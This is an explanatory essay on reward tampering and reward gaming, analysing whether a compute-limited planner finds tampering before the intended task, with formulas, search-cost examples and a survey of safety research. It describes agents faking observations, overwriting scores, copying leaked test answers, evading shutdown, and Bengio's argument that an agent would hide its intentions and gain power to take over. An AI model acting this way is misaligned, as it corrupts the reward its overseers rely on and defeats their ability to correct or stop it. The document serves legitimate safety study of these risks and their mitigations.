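# Whether a planner with limited compute finds reward tampering before it finds the intended task

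## The two plans open to a reward-maximising agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the results. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Designers choose the reward so that collecting it goes together with a task they care about, such as winning at chess or keeping a floor clean. But a reward is only a measurement, and sometimes an agent can raise the measurement by interfering with the equipment that produces it, which researchers call reward tampering. According to a good deal of theory, tampering can yield more reward than the task. Whether an agent with limited planning time would find the tampering plan before the intended one is a separate, less settled question.

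### A cleaning robot and its camera

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Suppose such a robot carries a camera, and a program gives it more reward the fewer messes it counts in each picture. An agent's *reward channel* is the sensors, code, records and people that compute and deliver its reward. Here, it consists of the camera, the program, the file that stores the score and any person who can correct it. The paper points out that the reward "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, a detail that textbook treatments leave out. An agent that acts broadly enough might reach that place.

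A robot that plans also needs an internal *world-model*, which predicts the results of its actions, including the reward. The robot can use it to simulate pushing the broom left before it moves.

The robot could respond to a coffee spill by mopping it up. This is the *honest solution*, which earns the reward by doing the intended task. The robot could instead drag a rug over the spill. The camera still works and the program still counts correctly, but the rule rewards the absence of visible mess, so the robot still earns the reward. This is *reward gaming*, which exploits a flaw in the reward rule and leaves the channel intact. The robot could also tape a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, or log in to the computer and set the count to zero. This is *reward tampering*, which raises the reward by interfering with the channel. An *exploit* is any plan that earns the reward without doing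 the task, and *reward hacking* covers both gaming and tampering.

The distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering comes from work at DeepMind. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, 2019), a gaming agent exploits a badly specified reward function, while a tampering agent changes the function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) extends tampering to the whole process that produces the reward, so feeding false information to an unchanged reward function also counts. The paper includes a small grid world for each kind of tampering. In the first, the agent hauls diamonds and rocks to a goal area, and stepping on certain tiles changes whether a rock or a diamond adds or subtracts a point. The highest-reward plan is to make both add a point and then haul in everything.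 The agent still has to do the hauling, so tampering need not replace all the work. In the second, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, which the paper compares to taping pictures to the camera lens.

The line between gaming and tampering is not sharp. The 2021 paper acknowledges that tampering with the inputs is itself a kind of gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated hand, trained on human judgements, that hovered between the camera and an object so that the evaluator thought it was grasping the object. They class this as specification gaming, a term they extend to tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed rewards from badly constrained environments, and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". A workable test is whether the channel would still measure the next piece of work correctly. A fresh spill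 elsewhere would still reduce the robot's reward after it used the rug, but not after it used the tape. By that test the hovering hand is gaming, because the camera and the evaluator work as well as before once the hand moves away.

The distinction between gaming and tampering is partly a matter of labelling, but it has two practical consequences. First, the remedies may differ. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a more accurate reward can in principle cure gaming, whereas tampering may call for stronger protection of the hardware, the software and the human feedback. Second, the distinction matters for search, because tampering usually requires objects outside the task, while gaming often needs only the moves and objects that the task already involves.

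*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) places an agent on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt. A simple sensor counts the cells that do not read as dirty. Covering a patch takes one action, while disposing of it requires the agent to go to the dirt, pick it up, go to the bin and drop it. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt ended with a sensor score of 24.0 and the honest one with 23.9, though the honest policy delivered 3.6 patches to the bin on average and the other delivered none. The covering policy gamed the reward without tampering with the sensor, which could not distinguish a clean cell from a covered one.

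### Agents with unlimited compute

Much of the early theory of tampering concerns AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner that no one could build. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it informally. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate, each with its own rule for handing out reward. It gives each environment a prior weight that shrinks exponentially with complexity. In the usual formula, a program *q* bits long gets weight 2^(−*q*). AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and uses the weighted mixture as its world-model.

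To choose an action, AIXI works out the expected future reward of every possible action, on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later step. Written out, with *h* for the history so far, *a* for an action, *o* for an observation and *r* for the reward it contains, the value of an action is

$$V(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r+\max_{a'}V(hao,\,a')\,\bigr]$$

where ρ is the mixture's prediction and the recursion runs to the end of whatever horizon the designer sets. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. Because the mixture ranges over all computable environments, no computer can carry out this calculation exactly, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) accordingly calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". The definition also leaves the agent outside the world it acts on. AIXI is not computable,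 so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) argued that a reward-maximiser of this kind would use a device for rewriting its own observations to set its reward to the maximum, once it had learned of the device. Such an agent compares every plan before it acts, so the order in which it finds them doesn't affect its choice.

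A real agent may not find the best plan. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it also earned reward for relieving artificial "needs". One button reset the needs at once. The reward from needs could never exceed 0.75 per episode, and on each of 200 sampled layouts some route that solved the task earned more than that. The best routes pressed the button once or twice and then went to the goal. Yet a standard learning algorithm solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button available, against 71 of 80 without it, and with the button its behaviour stayed close to random. These agents learned by trial and did not plan, so the result carries over to planners only loosely. It does show that we can't infer what a limited agent will do from which plan would earn it the most reward.

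### What a compute limit restricts

*Planning compute* is the amount of computation an agent can use to choose an action. Depending on the agent, researchers measure it in plans examined, simulated futures, or reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a language model writes while working on a problem). "Limited compute" can mean at least three kinds of shortage, which affect tampering and cleaning differently.

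Limited compute may restrict a planner's *planning horizon*, the number of steps it looks ahead. A robot that looks ten steps ahead cannot find a fifteen-step plan for taping over its lens. It also cannot find a two-hundred-step plan for cleaning the whole office, unless some reward along the way guides it.

The planner may also be limited in how many actions it considers at each step, which is called its *branching factor*. A robot that only considers driving, turning and mopping will never examine "pick up the tape", however far ahead it looks.

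The robot's world-model may also be too small or too inaccurate. Suppose the model includes furniture and dirt but represents the camera only as a piece of plastic. If the robot simulates putting tape over it, the model will predict no gain in reward, because the spill is still on the floor. More search does not help, because a planner with this model will reject the tape plan every time it examines it. A poor model can also lead the robot to choose a tampering plan that does not work, for example if the model leaves out a second camera in the office.

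Designers can set these limits independently. Leike and colleagues list the planning horizon, the number of search rollouts (simulated continuations of a position) and the capacity of the model as separate influences on an agent's performance. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) likewise scales down AIXI's prediction and planning separately, using a mixture of environment models that needs less compute for prediction and a resource-limited algorithm for planning. The effect on safety is less clear. Leike and colleagues note that better performance could make surprising, unintended behaviour more likely, but could also make the agent better at avoiding unsafe states. A claim that limited agents will or will not tamper is therefore of little use without specifying which limit is meant.

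### Short plans that are expensive to find

A plan that takes few steps to carry out is not necessarily easy to find. The planning compute an agent needs to find a plan is called its *search compute*, and it is separate from the number of steps in the plan.

Blind search takes more compute to find longer plans. With *b* actions available at each step, there are *b*^*d* possible sequences of *d* steps. Osei's cleaning agent has six actions, so covering the dirt underfoot is one of six one-step plans, while an eight-step delivery is one of 6^8, or about 1.7 million, eight-step sequences.

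But suppose the robot could zero its score by sending one ten-character command to the office computer. If sending a command counts as a single action, this plan is one step long. A keyboard offers 95 printable characters, so there are about 6 × 10^19 possible commands, and a robot with no idea what the right one looks like is very unlikely to find it. Cleaning might take 500 steps but very little compute to plan. If "move towards the nearest mess, then mop" is good enough, the robot compares six actions at each step, which makes 3,000 comparisons in all.

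A robot that has read the computer's manual can produce the command with almost no search, although the plan is just as long as before. Similarly, a solution can be harder to find than to check. Leike and colleagues use the example of a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Anyone can check a proposed route quickly, but no known method finds one quickly on every network.

### Two views of which plan comes first

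Some people expect an agent to find tampering first because the plan is so simple. Ring and Orseau describe a "shortcut", or rather a "short-circuit", to high reward. A larger office or a more awkward mess makes the cleaning plan longer, but the plan to tape over the lens stays the same length. Taping the lens once may also keep the reward high indefinitely, whereas floors get dirty again. A planner that examines short plans before long ones should therefore find the taping plan well before it finds a plan to clean the office.

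The opposing view is that tampering looks like a short plan only to somebody who already knows where the reward comes from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts a simple agent, which may merely associate high reward with actions that satisfy people, with a smarter one that understands its world well enough to see that it could exploit the memory location that holds its reward. Similarly, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter say an agent can learn that tampering increases reward if its trained model can predict the effect of tampering. In 2019 they judged that changing the reward function was beyond the agents of the time in most environments. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) also concerns advanced agents, which may conclude that their designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. A limited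 planner's model probably covers mops and spills but not the source of the reward, so the planner finds the plan to mop.

The two camps can agree on how many steps the tape plan takes. They disagree on how much computation an agent needs to find it, and in particular on how much the agent must understand before the search gets easier. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues leaves open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning or can come about in other ways.

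### Leaked answers and gamed checks

Experiments on language models don't settle the dispute. These agents do find exploits, but many of the exploits researchers have measured, and probably most, are leaked answers or gamed checks. For example, a coding agent finds the expected outputs in a file and copies them, or writes a program that passes the handful of tests without solving the general problem. In both cases the tests run as written and the score arrives unaltered, so the agent has gamed the reward without tampering with the reward channel. Editing the test file or overwriting the recorded score would be tampering.

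Denison and colleagues, in Metoyer's summary, found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. But a high rate of copied answers is weaker evidence of tampering in the strict sense, because an agent can copy an answer it comes across without knowing how its reward is produced. The two camps disagree about how hard it is for an agent to learn this.

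## Why tampering can be the shorter and better-paid plan

An agent that already understands where its reward comes from might prefer tampering to the intended task because tampering yields more reward, or because it takes fewer steps. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper contains the best-known arguments for both claims and uses a different kind of agent for each.

### The delusion box

In Ring and Orseau's setup, each observation the agent receives contains a reward between 0 and 1. The environment has two parts. The *inner environment* contains the task, such as an office with its floors and spills. The *delusion box* sits between the inner environment and the agent, and every observation passes through it. If the inner environment sends an observation *o*ᵉ, the agent receives *d*(*o*ᵉ), where *d* is whatever program the box is running.

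The agent chooses that program. Each of its actions combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a program for the box. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. A cleaning robot could leave it that way, or send a program that replaces the reward with 1 and leaves the rest of the observation alone. The robot would still see the coffee spill and could still mop it up, but its reward would be 1 whether or not it did.

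The model makes tampering easy in several ways. The box is always within reach, so the agent spends no steps getting to it. Nothing in the inner environment can read the program, so nobody there can detect the tampering by inspecting it. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists with the confidence their argument requires.

### How sure a reward-maximiser must be

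*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an informal version of the payoff argument. Its example is an agent that receives 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but one that is intelligent enough makes its sensors report the maximum reward. In the paper's formal model, the agent takes one action and receives one reward, so both plans have the same length and the agent picks the one with the higher expected reward. An agent with a 60% chance of winning would tamper if it thought tampering was 95% likely to work.

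Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 concerns an agent that collects reward over many steps. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let *r̄* be the average reward per step it expects from honest work in a world that has a box. If the agent uses the box and the box exists, it gets 1 at every step. Its expected average is therefore at least *P*, even if trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing. If the agent ignores the box, it gets *r̄* in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one. Using the box is better once

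$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \qquad\text{that is, once}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is about 67% sure that the box exists. An agent that averages 0.9 has less to gain, so it needs to be about 91% sure. An agent that already earns the maximum honestly has nothing to gain, so the threshold rises to 100%.

These figures are upper limits. The calculation assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward of 1 in every world without a box, which is implausible for a robot that averages 0.5 in worlds with one. If honest work earned *r̄* in both kinds of world, the condition would become *P* > *r̄*. For a robot that averages 0.9, the threshold barely changes. For one that averages 0.1, it drops from 53% to 10%. If the robot could send a program to the box while mopping as usual, without losing any reward when there was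 no box, any chance that the box existed would justify trying.

This result doesn't take into account the number of steps in a plan. Statement 1 is an argument that tampering yields more reward, and it would hold equally well if the plan for the intended task were shorter.

### A goal-seeker in a hurry

Plan length matters in Statement 2, which concerns a *goal-seeking agent*. This agent is rewarded only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, rather than receiving a stream of rewards. The reward starts at 1 and halves with every step the agent takes to get there. Suppose a robot's goal is to see a clean kitchen and then a clean hall. It could clean both rooms or program the box to show it two pictures of clean rooms.

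Write *f* for the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal, and *h* for the length of the honest plan. Faking the observations is worth at least *P* × 2^(−*f*), since it works if the box exists. The honest plan is worth 2^(−*h*) whether or not there is a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$P > 2^{\,f-h}.$$

If the fake takes two steps and the cleaning takes eight, a successful fake is worth 1/4 and the honest plan is worth 1/256. The threshold is therefore 2^(−6), or 1/64, so the robot will try the box even if it is 98% sure that there isn't one. If cleaning took 20 steps, the threshold would be about 1 in 262,000.

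Much of this comes from the agent's steep discounting. Few designers would halve the value of a goal for each step of delay. If the value shrank by 1% per step instead, the same six-step difference would give a threshold of 0.99^6, or about 94%. The honest plan would have to be about 414 steps longer than the fake for the threshold to fall to 1/64 again. So a shorter plan has a large advantage only if the agent discounts steeply or the plans differ greatly in length.

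The comparison also leaves out any work needed to reach the box. Without that work, an honest plan can never be shorter than the shortest fake sequence, because it also has to produce observations that satisfy the goal. But if the robot had to spend six steps finding a ladder and climbing up to its camera before it could show itself two pictures, faking would take eight steps, the same as the honest plan.

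Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates these arguments and remarks that they "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. The inequalities are simple and the algebra is right, but the step from the inequalities to behaviour is weaker, since Hibbard's version relies on the agent's exploration bringing *P* arbitrarily close to 1. Hibbard accepts that these kinds of agents would delude themselves, and proposes avoiding this by calculating an agent's utility from its learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations.

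### When a small chance is enough

In Ring and Orseau's model, reward never exceeds 1, so an agent that averages 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 per step by tampering. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, considers an agent whose reward has no such limit. A sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to the agent's computer, where it becomes the reward. The agent can raise its reward by making more paperclips, by altering the sensor so that it sends higher numbers, or by altering the computer so that higher numbers appear there directly.

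An agent that tampers could aim for a reward as large as 10^10000. Holtman points out that this would make tampering very attractive even if the agent gave it only a 1% chance of working. The expected reward would then be 10^9998, far more than the number of paperclips any factory could produce. Even if tampering took a thousand steps and the agent halved the value for each step, the expected reward would still be around 10^9697.

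Holtman's remedy is to cap the reward at a number *M*, so that the agent receives the smaller of *M* and the sensor's count. *M* is a high estimate of what the agent could produce even with much better methods, such as 5,000. Suppose the agent can make 4,000 paperclips per step without tampering. If a failed attempt at tampering earns nothing, a 1% chance of 5,000 is worth only 50, so the agent would do better to keep making paperclips. Tampering would be the better plan only if its chance of success were above 80%.

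The cap reduces what the agent can gain by tampering, but not the number of paperclips it could have made with the same time and resources. Holtman thinks this will prevent tampering in some cases. Designers still have to choose a value of *M* that will suit the agent for its whole life, and Holtman suggests giving people a way to update the value.

Capping rewards does little to prevent tampering that is likely to work. Amodei and colleagues note that a cap can rule out unlikely plans with extreme payoffs, but can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The same is true in Statement 1, where rewards are capped at 1 and the agent still uses the box when it is confident enough. Amodei and colleagues add that designers may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. Under a per-step cap, an agent that keeps control of its reward channel can collect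 the maximum indefinitely.

Metoyer's agents, which could press a button to relieve their artificial needs, had this kind of cap on the total. On a small grid simple enough to solve exactly, the best plan with the button earned only 0.012 or 0.048 more than the best plan without it, depending on how fast the needs grew. A small penalty for each press would therefore stop a perfect planner from using the button. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, even the agents that learned by trial and error solved the task in all 20 runs.

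Designers can also deter tampering by penalizing failed attempts. Holtman proposes placing alarm sensors around the paperclip counter and the computer, with a penalty for setting them off. If the penalty is 200*B*, where *B* is the most the agent could ever collect under the cap, a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms has an expected penalty of 2*B*, twice the most it could gain. This works only if the agent's world-model represents the alarms and the penalty fairly accurately. A very large penalty also gives the agent a reason to divert resources into defending the alarmed areas, which could endanger bystanders.

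An agent can be wary of the penalty even if it isn't real. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an agent that believes a very large negative reward is possible, although its true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids new schemes that might plausibly lead to the negative one, and it hands control to a trusted mentor when its prospects look poor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, roughly speaking, the agent's own planning will never cause an event that has a simple description unless a mentor has caused it before. This result would cover tampering only if tampering had a simple enough description.

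### Brief and lasting tampering

The argument so far assumes that the tampered reward keeps arriving once the agent has arranged it, but in practice somebody may notice and stop it. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes an agent that receives reward by pointing a camera at a number on a display. The agent could test whether its reward depends on the display or on what the camera sees by holding up a piece of paper with a different number on it, which might take a few steps. But to make sure the camera saw the highest number forever, the agent would have to protect the camera from people, asteroids and cosmic rays, and could always use more energy to make it a little safer.

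How long tampering must last depends on how much honest reward it puts at risk. Suppose an agent has *n* steps left and averages *r̄* from honest work. If it tampers, it gets 1 per step for *L* steps, after which its operators shut it down and it gets nothing. Tampering pays only if

$$L > n\,\bar r.$$

Suppose reward is capped at 1 per step and an agent with 1,000 steps left would average 0.9 by working honestly. Tampering would earn it more only if it then avoided shutdown for more than 900 steps. If its honest average were 0.1, just over 100 steps would be enough. A capable agent with a lot of work ahead of it would usually need to keep control for a long time. An agent with one step left has nothing to lose by being caught afterwards. Without a cap, even a capable agent wouldn't need to keep control for long, because a single step of enormous reward could outweigh everything it might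 earn honestly. A cap therefore affects which kind of tampering is worthwhile, as well as how much reward it yields.

Tampering could require a very long plan. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues compare a reward-maximising AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can simply take the fish once it is a full-grown grizzly. The bear's plan is short, but an AI would have to consider what its operators would do if they noticed, and it would depend on other people for electricity and replacement parts. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it would have to hide its intentions and gain power until it had a workable plan for taking over. It might keep doing its assigned work in the meantime to avoid suspicion.

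This is the strongest reply to the claim that tampering is the shorter plan, and it comes from researchers who think tampering is the best plan for a reward-maximiser. They assume the agent cares about reward until the end of time, which makes even a long takeover worthwhile. An agent that looked only a few steps ahead would not have this reason to attempt one.

Ring and Orseau's paper contains an early version of the same idea. Its first arguments treat the agent as immortal, but later ones let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the agent can keep its original code or turn into a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. Because the box supplies a reward of 1 as long as the code is intact, the best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its code. Ring and Orseau also suggest that a goal-seeker might look for a safe place before using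 the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Each of these adds steps that Statement 2 leaves out.

A planner that looks only a short way ahead is unlikely to discover a whole scheme of this length. *MONA*, a 2025 paper on training agents to plan over short horizons, says an agent may still carry out the early part of a long exploit by accident if that part also earns a high short-term reward, but calls this highly unlikely in the real world. Still, a cleaning robot might acquire an administrator's password because it opens more rooms to clean, and later need only one command to reach its score file.

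A short horizon can also make brief tampering more attractive. If the robot looks ten steps ahead and an inspector will find the tape after fifty, it counts ten steps of full reward and no shutdown. A planner that looked further ahead might reject the same plan. Lasting tampering doesn't always need a long plan. If nobody ever inspects the camera, one piece of tape is enough. How many steps it takes depends largely on how well people protect and check the reward channel.

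In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that take AI agents hours, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. Several still took 30 to 40 steps or more. None of the attempts earned any reward, and successful exploits might have used more tokens. The figures also do not isolate tampering, because agents could use answer files left in the environment as well as overwrite tools. The results do suggest that an exploit can use far fewer tokens than the task and still take many steps.

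The claim that tampering is the shorter plan is therefore most convincing for brief tampering, when the equipment is within easy reach and the agent needs the false reading only once. Statement 2 describes such a case, because a goal-seeker needs to see its goal satisfied only once. Many tasks given to software agents are similar, because a program reads the score at the end and a false score has to last only until then. Statement 1 involves lasting control, but it assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get it and doesn't address how many steps that takes. Neither argument shows that an agent can take lasting control of a well-guarded reward channel in fewer steps than it needs to do its job.

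## Which plan a truncated search reaches first

Whether a planner with limited compute finds reward tampering or the intended task first depends on how it searches. A small worked example covers most of the possibilities.

### Counting plans

Suppose a cleaning robot can choose among four actions at each step. Its simulator correctly predicts the reward from any sequence of actions, including actions that affect its camera, although a real planner might lack that knowledge. One sequence of six actions puts tape over the camera, and one sequence of twelve cleans up four spills.

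If the robot can't tell in advance which sequences are promising, it has to simulate them all. The tape plan is one of 4^6, or 4,096, six-step sequences, and the cleaning plan is one of 4^12, or 16,777,216, twelve-step sequences. (A robot that tries all the shorter plans first will examine about a third more.) A robot that can run 10,000 simulations will find the tape plan but not the cleaning plan, and so will one that can run five million. Each extra step quadruples the number of sequences, so 500 times as much compute adds only four or five steps to the length of plan the robot can find.

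The number of sequences that work also matters. If the robot could clean the four spills in any order, 24 of the twelve-step sequences would succeed. That is only about one in 700,000, and the robot would still find the tape plan first.

### Rewards along the way

Now suppose that each spill takes three steps to clean, and that the robot gets some reward as soon as it has cleaned one. It can then plan one spill at a time. It simulates all 64 three-step sequences, keeps the one that earns a reward, and starts again from there. Four spills take 4 × 64 = 256 simulations, while the tape takes 4,096. If the robot can run at least 256 simulations but fewer than 4,096, it finds only the cleaning plan. If it never looks more than three steps ahead, it won't find the tape plan however many simulations it runs, because the first three steps towards the tape earn no reward.

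*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) proves a general version of this result. Its algorithm in effect starts a new search from every position it reaches and puts more effort into the promising ones. If an ordinary search takes *T* steps, this one takes, at best, on the order of *q* × *T*^(1/*q*) steps with *q* well-placed starting points. With four starting points and a *T* of 16,777,216, that is 4 × 64, the same 256.

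Rewards along the way help less if some of them lead nowhere. Orseau and colleagues describe a search 100 steps deep, with two actions per step and 1,000 "clues" at the halfway point. Only one clue lies on the way to the solution, and the planner can't tell which. It also has to search below the misleading clues, which brings the total to about 1,001 × 2^51 steps. Without clues, it would still need more than 500 billion times as many steps (2^100).

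When the plans are shorter, misleading rewards can change which plan the robot finds first. Suppose that at every stage four of the robot's 64 sequences earn the same reward, but only one of them leads towards a finished job. In the worst case the robot has to search from 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 positions. Trying all 64 sequences from each position takes 5,440 simulations, so the robot again finds the tape plan first.

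Tampering can have intermediate rewards too. Suppose the robot has to fetch a ladder to reach its camera, and it earns some reward for fetching the ladder because it can also use the ladder to dust the shelves. If fetching the ladder is halfway through the tape plan, the robot can find that plan in 2 × 64 = 128 simulations, half as many as it needs for the cleaning plan.

### Unusual actions and learned proposals

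So far, the robot in the example can tamper using the same four actions it uses for cleaning. More realistically, tampering might require it to open a drawer or tear off a piece of tape. Suppose that adding such actions means the robot has to consider 20 actions at each step. The tape plan is now one of 20^6, or 64 million, sequences. Planning to clean one spill at a time takes 4 × 20^3 = 32,000 simulations, more than before but still far fewer than searching for the tape plan takes.

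A larger set of actions doesn't always favour the task. If the robot earned nothing until it had cleaned all four spills, it would have to search 20^12, or about 4 × 10^15, sequences, and the tape plan would come first by a wider margin than before. The robot could avoid this by trying the familiar actions first, because there are fewer twelve-step sequences of the four familiar actions (16.8 million) than six-step sequences of all twenty (64 million). But this ordering gives less protection if the tampering plan consists mostly of familiar actions, because only 98,304 six-step sequences contain exactly one unusual action.

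Many planners don't give every action equal attention. They use a neural network, trained on earlier work, that assigns a probability to each possible action. A planner can draw whole plans at random from such a network, much as a language model writes out a plan one piece at a time. If the steps of a plan have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*_d, the expected number of draws before that plan turns up is

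$$\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_d}.$$

Suppose the network gives each of the twelve cleaning steps a probability of 0.8. The whole plan then has a probability of 0.8^12, or about 0.07, so the robot needs about 15 draws on average to find it. If the network gives each of the six tampering steps a probability of 0.1, the robot needs an average of a million draws to find the tampering plan.

Levin tree search, which Orseau and colleagues improve on, uses these probabilities without random sampling. It examines positions in increasing order of their depth divided by the probability of the path to them. It therefore reaches a plan of depth *d* and probability π after examining at most 1 + *d*/π positions. This limit is about 175 positions for the cleaning plan and about six million for the tape plan.

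A short plan still has an advantage, because its probability is the product of fewer steps. The tape plan would be as likely to be drawn as the cleaning plan if each tampering step had a probability of 0.64. But a single improbable step can outweigh this advantage. If five of the tampering steps had a probability of 0.8 and the sixth had 0.001, the robot would need about 3,000 draws on average to find the tape plan. Anything that made the sixth step more likely, such as a note on the camera explaining how to cover it, would reduce that number in proportion.

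The following table shows how many sequences the robot has to examine or draw in each case.

| Search | Twelve-step task | Six-step tampering | Found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions, reward only at the end | 16,777,216 | 4,096 | Tampering |
| Four actions, task reward every three steps | 256 | 4,096 | Task |
| Twenty actions, reward only at the end | about 4 × 10^15 | 64,000,000 | Tampering |
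| Twenty actions, task reward every three steps | 32,000 | 64,000,000 | Task |
| Learned proposals, 0.8 per task step and 0.1 per tampering step | about 15 | 1,000,000 | Task |

### When the planner stops

The order in which a planner finds the two plans determines its behaviour only if it stops at the first plan that is good enough. If it instead uses its whole compute budget and then carries out the best plan it has found, the order makes no difference as long as it finds both plans within the budget.

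When the robot has four actions and a reward for each spill, both kinds of planner clean the floor on any budget between 256 and 4,096 simulations. On a larger budget, the planner that stops early still cleans the floor, but the planner that uses its whole budget also finds the tape plan and will choose it over cleaning if it yields more reward.

If the robot gets no reward until the end, extra compute can have the opposite effect. Both kinds of planner tamper on budgets from about 4,000 to 16.8 million. Above that, the planner that uses its whole budget also finds the cleaning plan, and it switches to cleaning if cleaning yields more reward than tampering. Finishing the task did yield more in Metoyer's experiment with the artificial needs. The planner that stops early keeps tampering however much compute it has.

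Which plan an early-stopping planner returns also depends on how much reward its designers count as good enough. Suppose they hope for excellent work and set the target slightly above the most that cleaning can earn. The robot finds the cleaning plan after 256 simulations, rejects it because its reward is below the target, and keeps searching until it reaches the tape plan.

Learned proposals make tampering rare in the example but don't rule it out. A robot that draws 100 plans and keeps the best has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing the tape plan. It would draw the tape plan in about 100 out of a million such decisions.

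### When nearby rewards hide a better plan

Planners often use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) describes the four steps that the search repeats until its compute budget runs out. The planner follows a path through the tree it has built so far, then adds a new position at the end. It estimates that position's value with a rollout, often by taking random actions from there, and uses the result to update the average reward of every action along the path.

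The best-known version is UCT, short for Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees. At each position it picks the action *i* with the highest value of

$$B_i=\bar X_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n_i}},$$

where *X̄*ᵢ is the average reward from simulations that took the action, *n*ᵢ is the number of those simulations, and *p* is the number that passed through the position. The square root is a bonus for actions the planner has neglected. Because it grows only with the logarithm of *p*, the planner spends most of its effort on actions that have done well so far.

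Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a case in which this works very badly. The planner moves along a chain of *D* steps and can leave or continue at each one. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of 1 − 1/*D*, leaving at the second gives 1 − 2/*D*, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing to the end gives 1. Until the planner has reached the end, every reward it finds further along the chain is lower than the reward for leaving at the first step, so it rarely searches there.

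According to Coquelin and Munos, the number of simulations before a variant of UCT with a larger exploration bonus first finds the reward of 1 can grow at least as fast as exp(exp(*D*)). Their bound for standard UCT is even larger, with *D* − 1 nested exponentials. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the proofs for rewards between 0 and 1. The corrected bound for the variant is 2^(2^(*D* − O(log *D*))), where O(log *D*) is a term that grows no faster than the logarithm of *D*. They prove a bound of the same form for the search rule in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. For standard UCT, the number of nested exponentials still grows in proportion to *D*.

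A chain of 30 steps shows where these numbers come from. Until UCT reaches the end, it leaves at least as often as it goes on at every position, so the number of visits at least doubles with each step back towards the start. The planner must therefore go on from the start at least 2^28 times, or about 268 million. But going on looks worse than leaving by at least 1/30, and the bonus can offset this only if *p* is at least e^(*n*/1800), where *n* is the number of times the planner has gone on. When *n* is 268 million, *p* must have more than 64,000 digits. By comparison, blind search through every 30-step sequence of two actions would take about a billion simulations.

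The problem is much less severe for short plans. For a chain of twelve steps, the same inequalities guarantee only that UCT needs at least 2,048 simulations, half the number of possible sequences. Aslanides (2016) tested a UCT planner on a similar six-step problem in *AIXIJS*, a thesis on small working versions of AIXI. One action gave an immediate reward of 4 and sent the agent back to the start, while forgoing it for all six steps gave a reward of 1,000 at the end. With a very small exploration bonus, the planner kept taking the 4. With a moderate bonus it found the best plan reliably, and with a large one only some of the time.

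A planner can also avoid the problem by keeping track of which branches it has finished. The chain has only *D* + 1 possible endings, and Orseau and Munos note that their bounds don't apply to a planner that never visits an ending twice. Moerland and colleagues studied a chain in which every early exit pays nothing. Standard Monte Carlo tree search needs about 2^*N* simulations to solve a chain of length *N*, although exhaustive search needs only about *N*. In their experiments, the standard search learned nothing on chains of 25, 50 or 100 steps, but a version that estimated how much of each branch remained unexplored did learn. This weakens alarms that end the episode at the first wrong step, because they make every wrong branch very short. A planner that can simulate such an alarm and cross off finished branches can find the one safe route quickly.

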